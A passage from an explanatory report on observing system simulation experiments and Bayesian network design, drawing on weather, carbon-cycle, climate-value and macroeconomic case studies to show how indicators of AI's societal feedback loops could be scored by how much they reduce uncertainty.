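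The US Navy had a similar experience. In *Impact of High-Volume GNSS Radio Occultation Data*, Christophersen, Ruston and Tyndall spent three months comparing forecasts that used about 6,000 profiles a day with forecasts that used about 28,000 a day. Without correction, the extra profiles improved humidity forecasts through much of the atmosphere but worsened forecasts of temperature and of geopotential height (the height at which the air reaches a given pressure), the latter by more than 3% in most regions. Either a small correction to the readings or a 0.1% change to a constant in the observation operator turned most of the losses into gains. Correcting the readings gave the better scores, but it works partly by moving the observations toward the model, so it could hide model errors that the observations ought to expose.

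Nobody has fully explained the bias, and Bowler and Lewis don't know why it hurt their forecasts more than those of other centers, some of which saw the standard deviation of their errors fall without any correction. They point out that the problem came to light only because the experiments used real observations. The ensemble method could hardly have found it, because it measures how far parallel runs disagree, and a bias that affects all the runs equally doesn't change how far they disagree.

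The simulations correctly predicted that forecasters could benefit from far more profiles, with diminishing returns, at least up to 20,000 a day and in the US system up to 35,000. But they did not predict that two of these three systems would do worse on important measures until someone corrected an error of less than one part in a thousand. A planner who bought the data because of the simulations would have made a reasonable purchase, but would have had problems using it for the first few months.

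### The Aeolus wind lidar

The Doppler wind lidar, a satellite laser that measures wind, existed only in simulations for decades. Hoffman and Atlas describe OSSEs in which wind readings corrected forecasts more effectively than temperature readings, with most of the benefit coming from winds above about 5.5 km. The European Space Agency launched the first one aboard the Aeolus satellite in August 2018.

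By then the early simulations no longer described the satellite, because engineers had reduced the laser's energy and changed how it fired. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore ran new tests, reported in *The expected NWP impact of Aeolus wind observations* (Horányi, 2013). The tests used real winds from balloons, aircraft and ground stations, so they were not an OSSE. The team kept only the part of each wind that lay along a single direction, which is all Aeolus would measure. These partial winds typically gave 70–75% of the benefit of complete ones, and they were most useful in the tropics.

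The team then made the winds less accurate to see how much error the forecasts could tolerate. Doubling the random error, for example from 2 to 4 meters per second, did only a little damage. A constant bias did far more. With a bias of 2 meters per second, winds that had clearly improved the forecasts now made them clearly worse. The team expected Aeolus to be useful if its random errors stayed around 2–3 meters per second and its biases below 0.5.

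Aeolus was noisier than that. ECMWF reported in 2020 that random errors were typically 4–5 meters per second for winds measured in clear air, and about 3 for winds measured from cloud. The satellite's biases changed over time and, for the clear-air winds, depended strongly on the temperature of its main telescope. The data gave a significant benefit only after researchers corrected these biases. Errors in wind and temperature forecasts two to three days ahead then fell by up to about 2% in the upper air over the tropics and in the polar regions.

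Rennie, Healy and colleagues later found improvements of 0.5–2% in wind forecasts over a longer period (*Aeolus positive impact on forecasts with the second reprocessed dataset*). At its peak, the signal reaching the instrument was half as strong as engineers had expected before launch. By mid-2022 it had fallen to 30% of that peak, and the benefit to forecasts had shrunk noticeably.

The pre-launch tests were therefore right that Aeolus would help most in the tropics, that it would be useful despite the extra noise, and that bias would be the main danger. They did not predict how weak the signal would be, which depended on the hardware. Horányi gave no overall percentage for the satellite's benefit to compare with the 2%. ECMWF also had a stake in the mission's success, since it helped develop the mission and processed the winds for the space agency. But weather services in Germany, France,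 the UK and India also chose to use the data in their daily forecasts.

Researchers have since used Aeolus to help make a new prediction. EUMETSAT's *Contribution to the NOAA OSSE to estimate EPS-Aeolus impact on NWP* (2024) describes an OSSE for a proposed successor, EPS-Aeolus. NOAA first calibrated its simulation for Aeolus, then added the successor. The Dutch weather institute KNMI simulated the readings for both. Clear-air winds had a random error of 5.7 meters per second for Aeolus and 1.7 for the successor, which also provided about three times as many winds from cloud.

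In the simulation, Aeolus reduced wind errors at the start of the forecast by about 4% and EPS-Aeolus by about 8%. Both figures are for winds about 12 km up, outside the tropics in the Southern Hemisphere, and both shrink later in the forecast. The 4% doesn't conflict with the real 2% at ECMWF, which comes from a different forecasting system, different regions and a later point in the forecast. The comparison between the two instruments is probably more trustworthy than either number alone, because any flaw in the simulation that affects both equally will largely cancel out. Cutting the random error to less than a third only doubled the benefit, which a buyer needs to know before paying for a better laser. EPS-Aeolus has not flown, so nobody can check the 8% yet.

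### Smaller cases and awkward ones

Hoffman and Atlas list five groups of OSSEs that they and others have run since 1985, and they report that real data later confirmed the results of two. One group estimated the relative value of two satellite scatterometers, radars that measure wind over the sea from the roughness of the water. The other estimated the value of the Atmospheric Infrared Sounder (AIRS), a NASA instrument that measures temperature and humidity, and the importance of removing the effect of cloud from its readings. Hoffman and Atlas give no figures, so it is hard to tell how closely the real data matched the simulations.

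Atlas worked on many of these experiments himself. SPIE's *Evaluating the impact of future remotely sensed data on hurricane prediction*, also written by OSSE researchers, states that their own experiments "correctly determined" the potential of several satellite instruments before launch. The people who run OSSEs are often the only ones with the data and expertise to check them, so their assessments have some value, but a list of successes they chose themselves can't show how often the method fails. It has failed at least once, when early OSSEs exaggerated the value of satellite temperature readings.

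The joint OSSE that counted against NASA and NOAA each spending $150 million is harder to judge. It may have saved the agencies $300 million. But when an agency decides not to buy something because of a simulation, nobody collects the data that could prove the simulation wrong. Mistaken rejections are therefore much less likely to be discovered than mistaken approvals, and the method's record probably looks better than it should. Agencies choosing between surveys would face the same problem.

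Ocean researchers have had less success. Their studies of how best to observe the tropical Pacific were inconclusive, which may be as unhelpful as a wrong prediction to an agency that has to make a decision.

In the most troubling case, cloud-affected satellite readings showed no measurable value in the US system but the most value in the European one. An OSSE built around the US system could have predicted the US result perfectly and still led the agency to give up on an excellent instrument. In a milder case from ROMEX, one set of profiles helped the US global model immediately but at first harmed the Met Office's forecasts.

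### When the predictions held up

There are too few cases here to calculate a success rate, but the better predictions were mostly about direction and shape, for example that more profiles would help by smaller and smaller amounts, that wind readings would help most high up, or that a satellite could tolerate noise but not bias. None of these accounts compares a predicted percentage with the one a real instrument later achieved. Ranking instruments takes less precision than predicting a percentage, which is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know what to collect first.

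Experience with the real instrument also helped. Researchers had used radio occultation since the 1990s and knew its random errors well, but nobody had operated a wind lidar in space before Aeolus, and the satellite's hardware produced the largest surprises. The OSSE for Aeolus's successor should be more reliable because researchers now have that experience. For a new survey question, a small pilot would provide similar experience by showing how people answer before anyone simulates ten years of results.

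Experience did not prevent the ROMEX bias, however. Researchers had long considered radio occultation accurate enough to use for correcting other instruments. A discrepancy of 0.05% didn't matter much with fewer profiles, but it became serious when the volume of data roughly tripled, because a bias shared across profiles doesn't average out. An OSSE that tests a large increase in data therefore needs to include small biases that researchers can safely ignore at current volumes.

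The weather centers also had ways to find out what had gone wrong. Several times a day, they could compare their forecasts with balloon and aircraft measurements and with one another's analyses. They could also rerun the same three months with a different correction each time. Much of the benefit predicted in the simulations appeared only after the centers did this work. Someone who measures a society once a year, with few independent checks, could have an equally damaging bias and take decades to notice it.

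## How is an indicator scored when the unknown is the strength of a feedback?

Weather researchers usually score an OSSE by comparing forecasts with the nature run, because the reason for buying a new instrument is to improve forecasts. Someone monitoring AI's effects on society instead wants to estimate the coupling strengths, and above all the loop gain. No indicator measures these directly, so researchers have to score an indicator by how much it would narrow the uncertainty about them. In the simplest case, they can calculate this with a short formula, without simulating any observations.

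### One unknown and one indicator

Suppose a model predicts that an indicator will read

*y* = *mθ* + *e*

Here *θ* (theta) is the unknown coupling strength and *e* is the observation error, which has variance *r*. The sensitivity, *m*, is the change in the reading when *θ* rises by one unit. The prior for *θ* is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with mean *θ*₀ and variance *v*.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of getting that reading for each possible value of *θ*:

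exp[−(*θ* − *θ*₀)² / 2*v*] × exp[−(*y* − *mθ*)² / 2*r*]

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and here the result is another bell-shaped curve. Its width depends only on the number in front of *θ*², which is −½(1/*v* + *m*²/*r*). For a bell-shaped curve with variance *w*, that number is −½(1/*w*), so the posterior variance *w* satisfies

1/*w* = 1/*v* + *m*²/*r*

Precision is the inverse of variance. The posterior precision equals the prior precision plus the squared sensitivity divided by the error variance. When the sensitivity is 1, this is the rule used to combine the temperature forecast with the thermometer reading.

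Suppose a coupling strength is uncertain by 0.5 either way, the indicator's sensitivity is 2 and its typical error is 1. The prior precision is 1/0.25 = 4, and the indicator adds another 4. The total of 8 corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.35, a reduction of 29%. Halving the error would raise the indicator's contribution from 4 to 16 and the reduction to 55%. Doubling the sensitivity would do the same, and so would taking four readings with independent errors. (These numbers are invented.)

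The reading *y* does not appear in the final formula. It affects only the terms that contain *θ* without the square, so it moves the center of the curve but doesn't change its width. Researchers can therefore score an indicator before anyone has collected it. They need only a reasonable guess at the error and a model to estimate the sensitivity. In *Quantifying Dynamical Proxy Potential through Shared Adjustment Physics*, Loose and colleagues (2020) calculated that a single error-free temperature reading from below the surface of the Irminger Sea, near Greenland, would reduce uncertainty about the heat crossing a distant undersea ridge by 19%, whatever the temperature turned out to be.

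### Several unknowns

With many parameters and many observations, the same rule holds for matrices, which are tables of numbers:

**W**⁻¹ = **V**⁻¹ + **M**ᵀ**R**⁻¹**M**

- **V** is the prior covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the prior variance of each parameter, and the other entries show whether an error in one parameter is likely to come with an error in another.
- **M** holds the sensitivities, with a row for each observation and a column for each parameter. **M**ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
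- **R** holds the variance of each observation's error on its diagonal, and any tendency for errors to occur together in the other entries.
- **W** is the posterior covariance matrix, and the superscript −1 means the inverse of a matrix.

A second step converts uncertainty about the parameters into uncertainty about the target quantity:

variance of the target = **NWN**ᵀ + *s*²

**N** is a row of numbers showing how much the target changes with each parameter. The last term, *s*², is the variance of the model's own error in calculating the target, which no observation can reduce.

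Kaminski and Rayner (2017), in *Guiding the evolution of the observing system for the carbon cycle*, call this procedure quantitative network design. Seismologists used it in 1994 to decide where to put earthquake sensors, and researchers soon adopted it to study where carbon dioxide enters and leaves the atmosphere. The score is the percentage by which the new observations reduce the target's uncertainty, compared with having no observations or only the existing ones. Kaminski and Rayner include in **R** the model's error in simulating each reading, so an indicator that agencies measure very accurately but nobody can model well counts as noisy.

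The loop gain fits this scheme if we take its logarithm. Since *G* = *a* × *b* × *c*, log *G* is the sum of the logarithms of the three coupling strengths, and each entry in **N** is 1. If those logarithms start out independent and equally uncertain, learning one coupling strength perfectly reduces the uncertainty in log *G* by only 18%. Learning two reduces it by 42%, and learning all three removes it. An indicator that responded only to the product could also remove the uncertainty in log *G*, but it would leave the individual strengths uncertain.

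### How this differs from a full OSSE

In a linear model with Gaussian errors, the error in a full OSSE's estimate is a single random draw from the distribution that **W** describes. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment many times to find the spread that the formula gives directly. The formula also saves computing time, because researchers can store the sensitivities and then test any combination of observations without rerunning the model.

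The formula accounts for random errors but not biases, so it would have missed the 0.05% mismatch that made the Met Office's forecasts worse when the office added the ROMEX data. Kaminski and Rayner point out that OSSEs can test the effect of a bias, because researchers can put one into the simulated observations. The formula also uses one model throughout, so it has the same weakness as an identical-twin experiment unless researchers add a realistic allowance for model error. OSSE results, though, may apply only to the system that produced them, according to a presentation published by US CLIVAR (2019), a US climate research program.

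Quantitative network design needs a model that responds realistically when its parameters change, but the model doesn't have to predict the right values. Kaminski and Rayner give the example of a regional model that reproduces small variations in carbon dioxide but has the wrong background level. It can still give correct scores if researchers allow for its errors. Similarly, a model of society could get the level of labor share wrong and still rank indicators correctly, as long as it correctly predicted how far labor share would move if a coupling strength changed. A model that omits an important process will probably get both the level and the response wrong.

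### What makes an observation informative

Loose and Heimbach (2021) identify three principles behind these scores in *Leveraging Uncertainty Quantification to Design Ocean Climate Observing Systems*. One is that an observation helps most if the same causes control both the reading and the target. In their study of the North Atlantic, surface temperatures mainly provided information about nearby exchanges of heat and other properties between air and sea. Temperatures below the surface reduced uncertainty across the basin, because they respond to causes that also affect distant currents. Oceanographers have traditionally looked for such connections with correlations, which can show that two quantities move together but not why.

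An indicator's usefulness for estimating a loop gain depends more on whether the same causes move both together than on how accurate the indicator is. Suppose the gain is the product of two coupling strengths whose logarithms are equally and independently uncertain. An indicator that responded only to the ratio of the strengths would not help estimate the gain, however accurate it was. If both strengths doubled, the gain would quadruple but the indicator would not change.

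The principle can also favor unexpected places. In 1996 Rayner and colleagues looked for the best place to add one carbon dioxide station for estimating the ocean's total carbon uptake. The best site was over the Amazon rainforest, the largest source of uncertainty about how much carbon the land absorbs. Once researchers know the land's total, they can work out the ocean's from the amount left in the atmosphere. When the team instead targeted the uptake of each ocean region, the Amazon station lost this advantage, because a better estimate of the ocean's total doesn't show how much each region absorbs.

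Loose and Heimbach's second principle is that redundant observations add less. If two observations respond to the same combination of parameters, the second mostly repeats the first, and the matrix formula automatically scores it lower. Their third principle is that sensitivity matters only relative to noise, as the ratio *m*²/*r* shows. *Adjoint Modeling and Observing System Design in the Subpolar North Atlantic* (Loose, 2019) compared two sections of a line of ocean instruments running from Labrador to Scotland by way of Greenland. Heat measurements from the western section improved the overall estimate of the ocean much more, largely because the climate signals there were less noisy. They were more useful than those from the eastern section even for the seas north of Iceland.

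### A test on Europe's carbon network

Kaminski, Rayner and colleagues (2012), in *Observing the continental-scale carbon balance*, applied the formula to a model of the world's vegetation with 13 types of plant and 57 uncertain parameters. Their main targets included plant growth in Europe and the net exchange of carbon between Europe's land and the atmosphere. They compared several networks, each with 20 years of hypothetical data. One had ten sites measuring carbon exchange directly, each covering one of the plant types found in Europe. Another used monthly air samples from 41 stations around the world, and each sample mixed the effects of many places and plants.

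The ten direct sites reduced uncertainty about both European targets, carbon exchange and plant growth, by about 99%. When the team removed the grassland site, the reduction fell by 69 percentage points for carbon exchange and 58 for plant growth, because nothing else in the network measured that kind of grass. The air samples alone reduced uncertainty more than the nine remaining sites did. Together, the nine sites and the air samples did almost as well as the full set of ten, so Kaminski and colleagues describe the air samples as insurance against gaps in the direct network.

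Nobody knows how many plant types a realistic model needs, so the team also tried dividing the vegetation more finely. With 250 types in Europe, leaving out 10 still lowered the score by about 20 percentage points. A monitoring agency would face the same risk if it chose a few precise surveys, each covering one known way for AI to affect politics or culture, and left an important effect uncovered. An indicator that responds to many causes would be a useful backup even if it never ranked first among single indicators.

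The team also compared two grassland sites and found that the one in southern Spain gave better results for plant growth than the one in northern Scandinavia. When the team reduced the measurement errors at both sites by a factor of 100, the two sites performed equally well. The Scandinavian site contained the same information but had a weaker signal, so better instruments or a longer record could make up for its location, although better instruments can't help a site that observes the wrong plants.

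The 99% figure is too optimistic for the real world. Kaminski and colleagues set the model's own error in calculating the targets to zero so that differences between networks would be easier to see, and they assumed that errors at different times and places were independent.

Kaminski and Rayner later used the same system to show why researchers should evaluate different kinds of data together. For Europe's carbon exchange, one direct-measurement site left an uncertainty of 0.29 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and two air-sampling stations left 0.21. Averaging the two separate estimates would leave about 0.18, but using all the data in one model left only 0.06. Each source alone leaves some parameters almost unknown, and averaging keeps that uncertainty in the result. In a joint estimate, each source can constrain parameters that the other leaves uncertain. The advantage shrank when they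 allowed for a model error of 20%, with the joint estimate leaving 0.10 and the average 0.19. For societal indicators, this is a reason to score economic and political data in one model rather than in separate ones, since the loop gain depends on both.

### Which uncertainty to reduce

A researcher who wants to learn about one coupling strength can rank indicators by its posterior variance. With several unknowns, a common alternative is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It is the average reduction in entropy:

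expected information gain = prior entropy − average posterior entropy

For Gaussian uncertainties in a linear model, this becomes

½ log₂(det **V** / det **W**)

The determinant, det, measures the overall volume of uncertainty, accounting for how the uncertainties in different parameters are linked. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits. An indicator that halves the uncertainty about one parameter scores one bit, and the indicator in the earlier example, which reduced uncertainty by 29%, scores half a bit. Unlike a sum of variances, the score doesn't depend on the parameters' units.

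Researchers can also minimize the variance of a particular forecast. The scores can rank indicators differently, as in an invented case with two coupling strengths, *a* and *b*, that start out equally and independently uncertain. One indicator halves the uncertainty about *b*, and another reduces the uncertainty about *a* by 20%. The researcher wants to forecast 3*a* + *b*.

| Score | Indicator of *b* | Indicator of *a* |
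|---|---|---|
| Reduction in uncertainty about *a* | 0% | 20% |
| Reduction in uncertainty about *b* | 50% | 0% |
| Expected information gain about both | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| Reduction in uncertainty about the forecast | 4% | 18% |

The indicator of *b* provides three times as much information, but most of it is about something that hardly affects the forecast. The two scores disagree because they refer to different targets. If both referred to the same target, such as log *G*, and everything were Gaussian and linear, variance and entropy would always produce the same ranking.

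A fourth score, the value of information, depends on what someone would do with the answer:

value of information = average result of the best action after seeing the reading − average result of the best action without it

An indicator's value is zero if no possible reading would change the decision. Suppose a government would intervene only if a loop's gain were above 1. An indicator that narrowed the estimate of one loop's gain from 0.3 ± 0.1 to 0.3 ± 0.02 would provide 2.3 bits of information, but the government would almost certainly leave that loop alone either way. If another loop's gain is estimated at 1.0 ± 0.3, an indicator that reduced the uncertainty to ± 0.2 would provide only 0.6 bits but could easily change the decision.

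### The value of settling climate sensitivity sooner

Climate researchers have estimated the economic value of learning about an unknown of this kind. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it depends on feedbacks that amplify or reduce the initial warming. According to *Economic Value of an Advanced Climate Observing System* (Wielicki and colleagues, 2013), clouds are the largest source of uncertainty in climate sensitivity.

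Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, studied CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission with more accurate calibration than existing instruments. Their calculation starts with the uncertainty in a measured warming trend:

variance of the trend = 12 × (natural variability + calibration error + orbit error) / (years of data)³

Each term in the brackets is a variance multiplied by the time over which successive errors stay correlated. Doubling the length of the record cuts the uncertainty in the trend by almost two-thirds. A better instrument lets us reach a given level of confidence sooner by reducing the two terms other than natural variability, which it can't remove.

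Cooke and colleagues assumed that the world would continue with its current emissions until an observing system showed, with 95% confidence, that temperatures were rising by more than 0.2°C a decade. Governments would then choose the best of several policies for cutting emissions. Higher climate sensitivity causes faster warming, so the date when the system reached that confidence would give information about the sensitivity. With a 2020 launch, CLARREO would reach the required confidence in 2040 if the sensitivity were between about 3.4 and 4.7°C. The existing satellites would reach it in 2040 only if the sensitivity were above 8.5°C.

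The team ran 924 possible values of climate sensitivity through an economic model and calculated the benefit of acting on CLARREO's data instead of the existing satellites' data. In 2008 dollars, the average benefit was $16.7 trillion if they discounted future costs and benefits by 2.5% a year, $9.0 trillion at 3% and $1.07 trillion at 5%. An earlier version, *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (Cooke, Wielicki and colleagues, 2013), gave $2–30 trillion, depending on the details of the decision. These figures include avoided climate damage but not the cost of cutting emissions. In that version, launching ten years later reduced the value by 27%.

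Earlier information did harm in one case: CLARREO's value was −$1.2 trillion when the team required governments to adopt the strictest policy and discounted the future at 5%. At that discount rate, the policy cost more than the damage it prevented, so learning sooner meant adopting a bad policy sooner. The loss came from the fixed response, because someone who can ignore a reading can't expect to lose by getting it for free. An indicator of AI's influence could do similar harm if it automatically triggered a badly designed law.

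These values depend heavily on the assumption that governments would act promptly once confidence reached 95%. The calculation also assumes that, by 2020, researchers would have found a way to greatly reduce uncertainty about aerosols, the airborne particles that affect how much of the sun's energy the Earth absorbs. Without that knowledge, a measured warming trend is much weaker evidence about sensitivity, because the same trend could come from strong feedbacks and a weak push or the reverse. Estimating a societal loop gain is difficult for a similar reason, since a fall in labor share could come from strong feedbacks or from rapid improvements in AI. In a related discussion paper for the research institute Resources for the Future, Cooke and colleagues add that the trillions are the value of a complete advanced observing system, not of CLARREO alone.

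The method can also compare two indicators of the same unknown. In *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, Golub, Wielicki and Mlynczak compared more accurate measurements of global temperature with more accurate measurements of how clouds affect the Earth's energy balance. They concluded that a system that substantially reduced the uncertainty about clouds would be worth more than better temperature data alone, even though temperature is the quantity people most want to predict.

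Scoring an indicator by how much it reduces uncertainty about *G* is more practical than scoring it by its value of information. For societal indicators, the value of information would be mostly guesswork, because there are no agreed figures for the cost of losing human influence or for the cost and effect of policies to prevent it. Where a decision depends on whether *G* is above or below 1, researchers could also report how often an indicator would place *G* on the correct side.

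### When sensitivity depends on the answer

The formula assumes that a unit change in a coupling strength always has the same effect on an indicator, which is not true in a feedback loop. When *G* is below 1, a one-unit change eventually adds up to 1/(1 − *G*). The sensitivity of this total to *G* is 1/(1 − *G*)², which is 1.6 when *G* is 0.2 and 25 when *G* is 0.8. Precision depends on the square of the sensitivity, so a measurement of the total with the same error adds 256 times as much precision when *G* is 0.8. An indicator that looks excellent in a nature run with a strong loop could therefore look almost useless in one with a weak loop.

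To calculate the expected information gain for a nonlinear model, researchers therefore draw parameter values from the prior, run an OSSE with those values as the truth, and record how much the entropy falls. They repeat this many times with new values and errors, and average the results.

In a linear Gaussian model, every repetition would give the same result, so one would be enough. In a nonlinear model, the spread of results matters as well as the average, because an indicator may become informative only when a feedback loop is close to running away. Each nature run can supply simulated readings for every indicator, so the same runs can be used to compare twenty indicators.

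Kubo and Sawada's study of climate tipping shows that the usefulness of observations depends heavily on the conditions in the nature run. They scored each set of observations by the share of 1,000 model runs that correctly predicted whether the rainforest or ocean current would tip, and averaged the results over 100 sets of random errors. In the rainforest model, observations with 5% error didn't help when natural temperature variations were small, but they helped greatly when the variations were large. It is easier to learn how a system responds when natural shocks cause it to change more.

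Kubo and Sawada found that predictions were accurate when the system's natural variability was larger than the observation error. Satellite records of the Amazon's greenness look good enough by this standard, with a ratio of variability to error of about 3. An instrument array that measures the Atlantic current had a ratio of only 0.6, since the current's strength varied by 0.9 million cubic meters per second and the error was 1.5 million. Kubo and Sawada derived the threshold from two simple models and kept the true parameter values the same throughout. The threshold is still a useful first check for a societal indicator, because a survey is unlikely to reveal a coupling strength if its error is larger than the changes it is supposed to track.

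An approach that takes less computation is to calculate the scores at one plausible set of parameter values and hope that the ranking holds at others. Dunbar, Howland and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Ensemble-Based Experimental Design for Targeting Data Acquisition to Inform Climate Models*, using a simplified climate model of a water-covered planet. They wanted to know which latitude would provide the most useful data about two unknown parameters that control tropical storm clouds. They calculated the scores with a relative humidity of 50% and an adjustment time of 7 hours, then tested four latitudes in simulations where the true values were 70% and 2 hours.

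The score was 1/det **W**, which gives the same ranking as expected information gain in the linear Gaussian case. In the test, the four latitudes scored 26.4, 13.9, 4.4 and 1.7. The team had predicted the order correctly but not the sizes. If the posteriors are roughly Gaussian, the gap between the best and worst latitudes is about 2 bits. The best latitude was 19° from the equator, in a zone where the model produces little rain. A climate scientist would probably have chosen the equator, where these clouds matter most, and got about half the top score. When the team let each design use data from three neighboring latitudes instead of one, the best location was near the equator.

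This is encouraging for anyone who needs only a ranking, but the test was easy in one respect, because Dunbar and colleagues used the same model to produce the data and to interpret them. They also found that their method became less reliable with noisier data from shorter periods.

### The cost of computing the scores

Calculating expected information gain can require a very large number of model runs. Shin, Kale and Howland (2026), in *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification*, report that few researchers choose experiments this way in practice. They attribute this to the amount of computing required, a lack of standard methods and the field's focus on developing techniques instead of serving particular applications. The number of possible combinations also grows too quickly with the number of candidate observations to test them all.

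Both teams reduce the computing required by using an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model trained on a limited number of real runs. Dunbar and colleagues needed about 100 runs of their climate model, whereas a conventional calculation typically needs about 100,000. Shin and colleagues trained their emulator on several hundred runs of a detailed weather model. Emulators can also help researchers choose which simulations to run. In *Calibrating Earth System Models with Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, Reichelt, Bouabid and colleagues propose using expected information gain to select the most informative parameter values for the next run of the full model.

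Shin and colleagues looked for useful observations before estimating any parameters. They varied all parameters across their plausible ranges and calculated how much of the variation in each output came from each parameter. An observation passed their test if a parameter's effect on it was larger than the noise, and if the parameter's independent effect was larger than its interactions with other parameters. In trials with simulated data, observations that passed made the estimates more accurate and less uncertain. The team assumed that the model had no structural errors, so the test finds observations that would be informative if the model were right.

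A simple model of society with a dozen variables would run in a fraction of a second, so researchers could average over thousands of nature runs on an ordinary computer without an emulator. A simulation of millions of individual people and firms would need shortcuts such as an emulator. Shin and colleagues' test would also take little computing time, so researchers could use it to shorten a long list of indicators before running a full OSSE on the rest, although it could reject an indicator that is useful only in combination with others.

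## Has anything similar been done for economies and societies?

Macroeconomists have come closest. They estimate models of whole economies whose most important parameters nobody can observe, and several have worked out which data series are most informative about those parameters. They choose among existing series instead of deciding what to start collecting, but the calculation is almost the same.

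### Which economic series to use

Many central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. In these models, households and firms plan ahead while random shocks, such as a jump in productivity, keep disturbing the economy. The parameters describe behavior, such as how strongly the central bank reacts to inflation or how often firms change their prices.

Estimates of these parameters can depend heavily on the choice of data. Guerron (2007), in *What You Match Does Matter*, estimated them with different sets of series. Estimates of habit formation, which measures how far people's spending depends on their past spending, ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, and estimates of the central bank's interest-rate smoothing ranged from 0.06 to 0.76. In the usual form of the rule, a central bank makes 94% of any interest-rate adjustment immediately at the lower smoothing figure, but only 24%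 at the higher one. When Guerron left out interest rates, the model forecast strong deflation after the central bank loosened policy, the opposite of what economists expect. The 2010 journal version (Guerrón-Quintana) favors a set of seven series.

Two teams later ranked the possible sets of series for one model and reached nearly opposite conclusions. The model, a simplified version of a well-known one by Smets and Wouters, produces seven series that statisticians also measure in real economies: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate. Only four shocks drive the model, so it implies exact relationships among the seven series that real data never satisfy. Standard estimation methods can therefore use only four series at a time, which gives 35 possible sets.

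Canova, Ferroni and Matthes (2013), in *Choosing the variables to estimate singular DSGE models*, recommended using output, consumption and investment, plus either wages or hours. One of their tests measured how close each set of variables came to distinguishing every parameter from the others. Output, consumption, investment and wages scored highest, with 186 out of a possible 189, while consumption, investment, inflation and the interest rate tied for last with 183. In another test, output, consumption, investment and hours lost the least information compared with all seven series.

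Iskrev and Ritto (2016), in *Choosing the variables to estimate singular DSGE models*, a comment on that work, put the same sets through a different calculation:

1. They gave the model's parameters values close to published estimates.
2. For each of the 35 sets, they calculated the Fisher information in 150 observations. This is the general form of the precision that observations add in the linear Gaussian formula. It accounts both for how strongly each parameter affects the data and for whether changes in other parameters could produce the same effect.
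3. They inverted the result to get the smallest typical error that an unbiased estimate of each parameter could have.
4. They combined these errors into four overall scores, which covered all 24 unknown parameters, the 17 that don't describe the shocks, or six that economists often argue about.

As a set, consumption, investment, inflation and the interest rate came first on two of the four scores and in the top three on the other two. The set with output, consumption, investment and hours, which Canova and colleagues had rated most informative, came last on three scores and second to last on the fourth. The table gives the smallest achievable error for some of the parameters.

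| Parameter (true value) | Consumption, investment, inflation, interest rate | Output, consumption, investment, wages | Output, consumption, investment, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank's response to inflation (2.03) | 0.30 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Link between current and past price rises (0.47) | 0.04 | 0.21 | 1.19 |
| Price stickiness (0.65) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Labor supply (1.92) | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
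| Size of technology shocks (0.46) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Average for the six much-debated parameters | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

The set that did best overall did so largely because it includes both inflation and the interest rate. Without them, a researcher has to infer the central bank's behavior from its effects on spending and work, which many other things also influence. But no set was best for everything, and the one that did worst overall gave the most accurate estimate of the size of technology shocks of any set in the table.

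Iskrev and Ritto also found that a series can respond strongly to a parameter and still be of little use for estimating it. The labor supply parameter had its strongest effect on output, wages, inflation and hours, yet estimating it from those four series left an error of 1.31, compared with 0.16 for output, consumption, wages and the interest rate. Other parameters could change the first four series in much the same way, so one couldn't tell from the data which parameter was responsible. Someone choosing indicators of AI's effects could easily make the mistake of picking the ones that AI changes most.

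### Which team was right?

To check their ranking, Iskrev and Ritto generated 400 artificial histories from the model, each with 150 observations, and estimated the parameters using six of the ranked sets. This was an identical-twin OSSE, though they didn't call it one. For the six much-debated parameters, the sets ranked in exactly the order the formula had predicted. The formula was less accurate about the size of the errors. It predicted that the worst set's average error would be seven times the best set's, but in the simulations it was only three times as large. Dunbar and colleagues' climate test also got the order right but the sizes wrong.

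Canova and colleagues ran a smaller simulation. They generated one artificial history and calculated a 90% range for each of 23 parameters. With their preferred sets of variables, four of the ranges did not contain the true value. With consumption, investment, inflation and the interest rate, nine did not. They report that their conclusions did not change when they repeated the exercise on 50 histories.

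The larger simulation is more convincing about which data are most informative, because it measured the errors directly and used many more histories. Canova's team also combined the data with priors, which can pull estimates away from the truth when the data are weak. But both teams found that the set Iskrev and Ritto favored contains little information about government spending. It includes consumption and investment but not output, so a researcher can't work out what remains of output after those two. In Canova's simulation, the estimated size of government spending shocks was between 0.07 and 0.11 when the true value was 0.61, and the fitted model predicted that extra government spending would have almost no effect. A planner interested in fiscal policy should therefore reject the set that is best on average.

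The results also depended on the parameter values. When Iskrev and Ritto used the values that Smets and Wouters had assumed before seeing any data, the best overall set of indicators changed, and the best set for an individual parameter stayed the same for only 3 of the 24. This contradicts Canova and colleagues' argument that the ranking hardly depends on the parameter values, and Iskrev and Ritto recommend averaging the score over the prior. The bottom of the ranking changed less. Output, consumption, investment and hours stayed at or near the bottom on most scores, even in a version of the model with seven shocks. When coupling strengths could plausibly be weak or strong, the list of indicators to avoid may be more reliable than the choice of the best set.

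Each team used the same model to generate its data and to interpret them, except in one test by Canova and colleagues. Economists who want to use all seven series often add shocks or measurement errors to a model until it has as many of them as there are series. Canova and colleagues tried this on data from the four-shock economy, which had none of these additions. With three unnecessary measurement errors, 13 of 22 ranges missed the true value, and with three unnecessary shocks, 14 of 20 did. Many of the ranges were very narrow, so a researcher would have been confident in the wrong answers. Using three more series made the estimates worse because the model used to interpret the data was slightly wrong. An OSSE of society should include a test like this, since nobody knows which shocks drive a real society.

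### What each series adds

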